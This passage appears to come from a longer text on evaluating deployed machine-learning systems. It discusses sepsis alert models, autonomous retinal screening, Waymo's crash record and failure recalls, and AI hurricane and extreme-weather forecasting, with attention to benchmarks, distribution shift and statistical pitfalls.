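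This is partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so these orders predict sepsis very well in old records. But on the ward, the score rises after the doctor has acted, when a warning is of little use. The network that relied on doctors' ink marks around skin lesions had the same fault. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list two other likely causes: Epic had not judged the model against a clinical definition of sepsis, and the model generalized poorly to new hospitals. Ostermayer and colleagues also suspect that their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those in Epic's data, but they did not test this.

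Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems just after each had retrained and installed the new version. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
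|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

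No single threshold would have suited all four health systems. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer, at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. Differences between patients are only part of the reason. Each site had also retrained the model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at two sites. The table also shows why a buyer can't judge a system by its AUROC. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

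The 60% figure is too favourable. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If these cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and between 48% and 54% at the other three sites.

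Nurses and doctors also see more false alarms than these figures suggest, because the figures count each patient once, even one who had ten false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every correct one. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24.

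Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which muted the later, useful alert.

Wong and colleagues also calculated AUROCs for individual scores and got values between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Retraining may explain some of the gap between the two studies, but the method may too, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged over separate hours of the stay.

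Predicting sepsis is also a less clearly specified task than reading digits, because experts define sepsis in several ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently ran a retrained second version of the model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system and compared the same scores with three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. They found no decline in performance over five and a half months, which is encouraging, but the period is short.

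The studies differ on how much the new version adds to a doctor's judgement. Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a blood test that often signals a suspicion of sepsis. For the sepsis definition used in training, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the cutoff and found much smaller drops, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

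Live use can also inflate measured accuracy. Under the definition in Wong and colleagues' study, a patient has a suspected infection only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. None of these three studies of the new version measured whether the alerts saved lives.

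### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects this damage. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer, not the clinic, accepts legal liability for the results.

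Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye. One part of the program checks whether the images are sharp, well lit and correctly framed, and another looks for signs of disease. The program then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and needs a specialist, or that the patient doesn't have more than mild retinopathy. It is designed to abstain if the images aren't good enough. If staff can't get good images, the program advises them to use drops that widen the pupils.

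*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The trial had no comparison group, and every participant had both the AI test and a more thorough examination, which an independent reading centre graded. The manufacturer had frozen the program beforehand. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA.

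An almost identical program had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, but the 10-point drop in the trial reflects more than distribution shift. In the laboratory, experts graded the same photographs that the program used. In the trial, specialist photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina, so the graders could see disease outside the program's photographs. The clinic staff also had only four hours of training.

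Of the 238 participants with full results whom the program flagged, 173 (73%) had the disease. About a quarter of all participants with full results had it, partly because the researchers had deliberately recruited people at higher risk. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 9% of referrals would be correct at a clinic where 1% of patients had the disease. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (2018) reported a similar result for a different program. Only 2 of 193 patients had the disease, and just 12% of the positive results were correct, although specificity was 92%.

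Getting usable photographs also took extra work in the trial. Although 96% of participants eventually got a result, only 65% completed the photographs at the first attempt, and 24% needed drops. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tried the program at a German diabetes hospital without using drops or retaking images the program rejected. Only 63% of the 875 patients got a result, close to the first-attempt figure in the American trial.

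Most of the failures had ordinary causes. The program could give a result for only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres, and cataracts often blocked the view. One nurse failed to get any image from 16% of patients, and another from 3%. A student learning to use the camera took 47% unusable images on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months.

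When the program did give a grade, the grade matched the specialist's eye examination in 54% of cases, was too severe in 41% and too mild in 5%. These errors mostly send people to a specialist unnecessarily. The FDA authorised the program for adults of 22 and over without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, but the hospital's patients included children as young as 8 and people who had already been treated for the disease.

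Results from routine use were better. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers 1,350 patients, 15% of whose images were unusable. Two specialists agreed with all 795 of the program's "no disease" results. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.4% of such results are wrong, though this counts only errors the specialists could detect from those images.

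The largest field study evaluated another program, Google's ARDA, which has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. Some diabetes clinics there relied on the program alone to examine patients' eyes. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), American eye specialists graded a random sample of images roughly every three months. Among 4,537 images from 45 sites, the program's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It rated the few severe cases it missed as moderate, a rating that still led to a referral.

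These figures leave out images on which the three graders could not agree and images too poor to grade. ARDA rejected 21% of the sample, and 33% among people over 60. Clinics refer patients whose images are rejected to a specialist, which creates many extra appointments. The regular sampling is unusual and valuable, but it can't detect a modest decline quickly. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 137 severe cases, and the sampling included only 146 over four and a half years, or about eight per quarter.

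Programs can also reject too few images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade from the photographs, 21 of them because of cataracts. The program being tested accepted more than 90% of those 50. This lowered its rejection rate, which a buyer could mistake for an advantage.

Many people with diabetes never have the eye examination they are supposed to get, so the value of these systems depends on how many patients they reach as well as on their accuracy. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI examination during their diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those whom the clinic referred to a specialist in the usual way. Because more patients are examined,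 a program that misses one case in eight may find far more disease than a specialist who misses none, though this helps only if the people it flags go on to get treatment. In ACCESS, 64% of those with an abnormal result saw an eye specialist afterwards.

### Other sites, later years and new equipment

A trial's confidence interval reflects the chance involved in which patients took part, but not the differences between the trial's hospitals and others. In the sepsis study, the AUROC at each site had a margin of error of only about 0.01, yet it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four sites. If those sites were a random sample of hospitals, a standard calculation would predict an AUROC between about 0.71 and the maximum of 1 at a fifth hospital. Enrolling more hospitals would narrow that range much more than enrolling more patients at the same four sites.

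The difference between groups in a randomised trial usually applies to other hospitals better than an absolute figure does, because a change that affects both groups equally doesn't alter the difference. But it applies only where usual practice matches the trial's control group. MASAI compared AI-supported reading of mammograms against reading by two radiologists. American clinics generally use one, so the trial doesn't show whether the software would improve on their current practice, and most of the saving in workload would disappear.

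When a trial's outcome takes years to measure, a newer version of the software can be released before the results are published. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. By then the manufacturer had a newer version. When Norwegian researchers ran both versions on past mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more cancers would therefore get a second reader with the newer version. It is probably at least as good as the older one, but the evidence for this comes from past mammograms rather than the trial.

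A program's accuracy can drop as soon as the equipment changes. A program from Singapore was trained on retinal images that clinical experts took with fixed hospital cameras after widening the patients' pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested it on 11,199 people in India, using images that field workers took with a handheld camera without widening the pupils. The program identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral.

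The maker of IDx-DR ran a new study when it adapted its system to a handheld camera, although the part of the program that checks image quality was essentially unchanged. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The company consulted the FDA on the study design, then enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023.

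## Operating records of driverless cars and weather models

Waymo's driverless taxis and the machine learning models that forecast hurricanes both have long public operating records. An operating record grows for as long as a system runs, so it can include events too rare to show up in a clinical trial, which stops after a set number of patients. Neither record has a randomised control group, so researchers have to construct the comparison with human drivers or older forecasting methods themselves. Most disputes about these records concern how researchers constructed that comparison.

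### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. A federal order requires the company to report its crashes. Waymo compares them with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, no matter who was at fault:

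| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

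The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison covers only 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' descriptions of driverless car crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The test is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as a yes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

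Their figures also help explain the last row of the table. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was in front 13 times and behind twice. Waymos hit other vehicles from behind at a rate 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% below the human rate, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Matching the roads

Human crash rates vary so much from place to place that a national average would be a poor benchmark for Waymo. The company starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, which it also excludes from its own record. Then it uses importance weighting, as with scans, to weight each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their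 driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the matching benchmark is 4.8.

Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes upward, because federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of these crashes to the police. Dividing the reported rate by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries in this way.

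The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and got 1.27, which would have been about 1.87 if they had corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the corrected figure from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's benchmark is the better match if its taxis spend most of their time in the dense centre. Waymo's rate is lower on either benchmark, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

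Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, and the missing adjustment may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, perhaps because taxis work late.

### Objections and replies

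Waymo produces much of this evidence itself. It says that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The institute's study is more independent, but not fully, because it had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash accounts. No national rule requires driverless car companies to report their mileage.

Other critics object to the human benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving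 recent models. Both benchmarks still include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend including them if the question is how people actually drive, but add that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes in the institute's data were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

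The cars can also ask a remote worker for information in confusing situations. Waymo says an outside audit found this arrangement in line with good industry practice. Remote help is a minor objection for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis, because the workers come with the service. It matters more to anyone using the cars' record as evidence about the software alone.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

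In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. They used a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence is

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

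At the end of June 2026 Waymo was about 4 million miles short of that distance. It has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July and had probably driven around 360 million by early December.

But the calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's has at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count this crash.

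The national death rate is also a poor match, because it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On ordinary streets in the urban areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. The distance needed depends on both the benchmark and the number of fatal crashes:

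| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed, national rate (1.09) | Miles needed, local rate (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 580 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 710 million | 350 million |

If Waymo had one fatal crash by June 2026, it would pass the comparison with the local rate but fail the one with the national rate. With two, it would fail both, though the local one only narrowly. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

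A fleet can fail this test and still be safer than human drivers. One with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing its first 275 million miles without a death. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because there were 3 crashes where 58 were expected, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

### Familiar streets and new cities

Other road users can do almost anything, but Waymo brings driving closer to a fixed task by limiting the conditions its taxis drive in, known as the operational design domain. The taxis use streets the company has mapped in advance, and the cities in its record get little or no snow. None of the miles in the comparison are on freeways. These limits keep most inputs close to ones the developers have already tested, and they let the company expand one condition at a time. The benchmark has the same limits, so the comparison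 is fair, but it applies only to driving under these conditions.

A new city changes the street layouts, the local driving habits and perhaps the weather. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* counts 15 American cities with a Waymo service, while the published comparison covers five areas:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
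|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less than the human rate. If these five areas were a random sample, the kind of calculation used for the sepsis model's hospitals would predict between about 0.2 and 1.1 injury crashes per million miles in a sixth area. Even the upper figure is well below the lowest human benchmark. But Waymo chose these areas, and they are warm, so the prediction is a poor guide to a city with icy streets. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not carry over to new locations.

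A fleet has no record in a new city, and how far it must drive before its record there is informative depends on the outcome being measured. At the average human rates in Waymo's comparison, a fleet must drive about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. For serious injuries, it must drive 14 million miles without one, which is more than Waymo has driven in Atlanta. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate.

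### Why forecasting suits learned models

Traditional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric motion on supercomputers. A learned model is instead trained on about 40 years of detailed global records to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, as WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025) explains. Few tasks offer so much consistent data. A warming climate makes some states of the atmosphere more common, but a given state still develops according to the same physical laws, so the change is mostly covariate shift.

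Forecasters also find out quickly whether a model was right. They can check a five-day forecast after five days, whereas the Swedish breast screening trial needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. The US National Hurricane Center could therefore test learned models alongside its existing ones and begin using them in June 2025. Most learned models still rely on a physics-based system for the estimate of current conditions they start from.

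### The 2026 hurricane season

Google DeepMind's model had the best overall forecasts of both track and strength in the 2025 Atlantic season, according to an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, adds that the model's performance varied from storm to storm. Its greatest success was Hurricane Melissa. Largely because of the model, forecasters predicted while Melissa was still a Category 1 storm that it would reach Category 5.

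Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported Franklin's figures for the next season in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to September 6, DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the Hurricane Center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better.

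These figures come from an unusual season. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October, so all the hurricanes in them were in the Pacific. The forecasters who write the official forecast consult DeepMind's model, so the two aren't independent. They also accept some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden changes, since an evacuation order is hard to reverse. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts kept changing sharply. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

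The first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, was a harder test because the models' forecasts differed. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore as a Category 2. The Hurricane Center had followed DeepMind's model closely from the start. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, its director said that the physics-based models had been inconsistent, while the machine-learning models had a good record so far.

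*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, an AFP article published in The Straits Times in November, describes how specialists at the Hurricane Center decide which models best fit a storm, blend them, and check the results against aircraft and satellite data. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. The article also cites an August 2026 DeepMind paper, which found that the three-day forecasts from DeepMind's model were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

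One learned model's success doesn't guarantee another's. The European weather centre's AI model showed promise in predicting storm tracks in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming typical behaviour for the time and place. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet apply to the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

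### Weather beyond the record

One learned model could not forecast strong cyclones after they were removed from its training data, so researchers have looked for the same weakness in real records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a point on land broke that point's record for the month. Heat records alone accounted for 162,751 cases. They compared three learned models with the European centre's main physics-based model. The learned models were mostly more accurate over the whole year, but the physics-based model was better on records at nearly every forecast length. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a limit.

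Three papers from October 2026 question what this result means. The learned models in the test each gave a single forecast, and most had been trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 41 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 42 °C, the best forecast by squared error is 40 °C. Researchers who look only at the days when the record fell will always find this forecast 2 °C too low, even though it is the correct average. A physics-based model simulates one possible day, so it sometimes predicts 42 °C and is sometimes wrong.

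A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. At every forecast length, 39% to 45% of heat records were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a DeepMind model. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for record heat had a 24% lower average squared error than the physics-based ensemble's. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed a similar share of records to WeatherNext 2, but its probabilities were still less accurate.

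Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also studied 2022, using thresholds set increasingly far above the old records. The learned ensembles kept their lead for heat and cold, and for heat the lead grew. For wind it shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. They also found that the ranking of models in older single forecasts could reverse when they changed the dataset used as the truth.

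Which model scores better also depends on how researchers count errors. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes the lead author of the original study, tested single forecasts again. The learned models mostly missed records, while the physics-based model mostly raised false alarms. The physics-based model scored better when only actual records were counted, because this left out false alarms. When false alarms were included, the learned models generally scored better. A weather service that uses single forecasts for its warnings therefore has to decide which error does more harm before it can say which model is better.

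The evidence no longer supports a general claim that learned weather models fail beyond the historical record. A temperature that is new to one place may be common in another, so a local record may differ only mildly from the training data. GraphCast, one of the three models in the original study, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. The ensemble results cover one year of heat, cold and wind, and they don't show how well the models would predict a storm stronger than any in their training data.

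### What the averages hide

A good average can hide a serious fault. If Waymo's cars mishandled a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles, and someone got hurt every time, that fault would account for about 27 of the injury crashes in the record. Fixing it would raise the overall reduction only from 82% to 85%. Because the cars share their software, the fault would recur in every city until the company fixed it, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only that person's driving.

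Waymo also pools all versions of its software and hardware to get enough miles for statistical tests. If a new version doubled the injury rate over its first 10 million miles, it would add only about seven crashes to the 183. Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The crash comparison doesn't include traffic jams without a collision.

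Average track error has a similar weakness, because it gives a storm far out at sea the same weight as one heading for a city. Forecasters can at least examine each storm within days. Some of the most useful warnings about driverless cars come from outside the crash statistics. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service because of problems around construction sites, although federal data showed no crash linked to freeway construction in Phoenix, its largest market.

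## Case reports of failures outside expected conditions

Crash rates can show that a fleet has a problem, but to learn how it arose, investigators reconstruct individual failures from logs, video and interviews. Five questions help to compare the cases: what did the developers build the system for, what changed, did the system detect the change, what did the fallback do, and did the repair work? Many of the best documented cases involve Waymo, partly because its fleet is large and partly because US law requires it to report safety defects to the government, which publishes the reports.

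### A pedestrian away from a crossing

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber was developing the car to drive itself on city streets, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its full report in 2019.

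The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. At 44 mph, hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres. But Uber's designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

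The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before acting, because Uber had worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking. The employee had been looking at her phone and didn't brake until after the impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The misclassification mattered only because the rest of the design depended on correct classification. A program that braked for any large object approaching the car's path wouldn't have needed to identify the object.

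Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the delay. In a simulation with the recorded data, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but weak evidence that the software would handle other situations its designers hadn't thought of.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

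The software detected the water but responded wrongly, so better detection would not have saved this car. Slowing down is right for a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would get hit from behind. But if a needless stop costs \$50 and driving into deep water costs \$100,000, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 0.05%. A car with passengers should stop at an even lower chance.

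Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns them all, it could change their instructions remotely without bringing them to a garage. On the day of the accident, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and new maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. A letter from the regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), shows that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy on 11 May.

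The temporary remedy works only if Waymo knows in advance where and when a road may flood. On 20 May more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. One car needed recovery, and the water held up "a handful" of others. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which weather forecasts can't predict.

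Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was in a Waymo that got stuck in water three times, and remote workers had to reverse it out twice. She said it also drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that the software hadn't detected the water this time. Confirming this would require evidence beyond her account, such as the car's logs.

Waymo prepared better for a storm in San Francisco on 18 November. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but at least two cars still got stuck before it paused the service. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking intersections, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. If they stopped because they had detected the water,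 they made the opposite mistake to the car in San Antonio. That mistake was much less harmful, though it also affected other drivers.

### Freeway construction sites

Waymo's problems with freeway construction recurred after two attempted fixes. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

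*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives two causes for the May incidents. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. These need different repairs, because better recognition won't stop a car from driving into a construction zone it has already recognised. The report doesn't specify how many of the seven cars had each problem. Waymo addressed both causes in new software, which all its driverless cars had by 29 June.

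On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, on US Route 101. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere. It said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

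The new incidents show that the repair was incomplete. It may still have helped, but nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed correctly before and after it. A regulator has good reason not to wait for that figure when people are working on the road.

### School buses and a software update

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, after a change to Waymo's software, its cars would stop for these buses but then drive past them while children were still getting on or off.

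NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have a feature that stops them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature was old and had not caused this behaviour before. It failed because the predictions it received had changed, a distribution shift inside the system that testing each part separately could easily have missed.

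Waymo released the new version widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first incident on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after the rate of such incidents rose. The regulator opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports. By 17 November every car had a corrected version, and in December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

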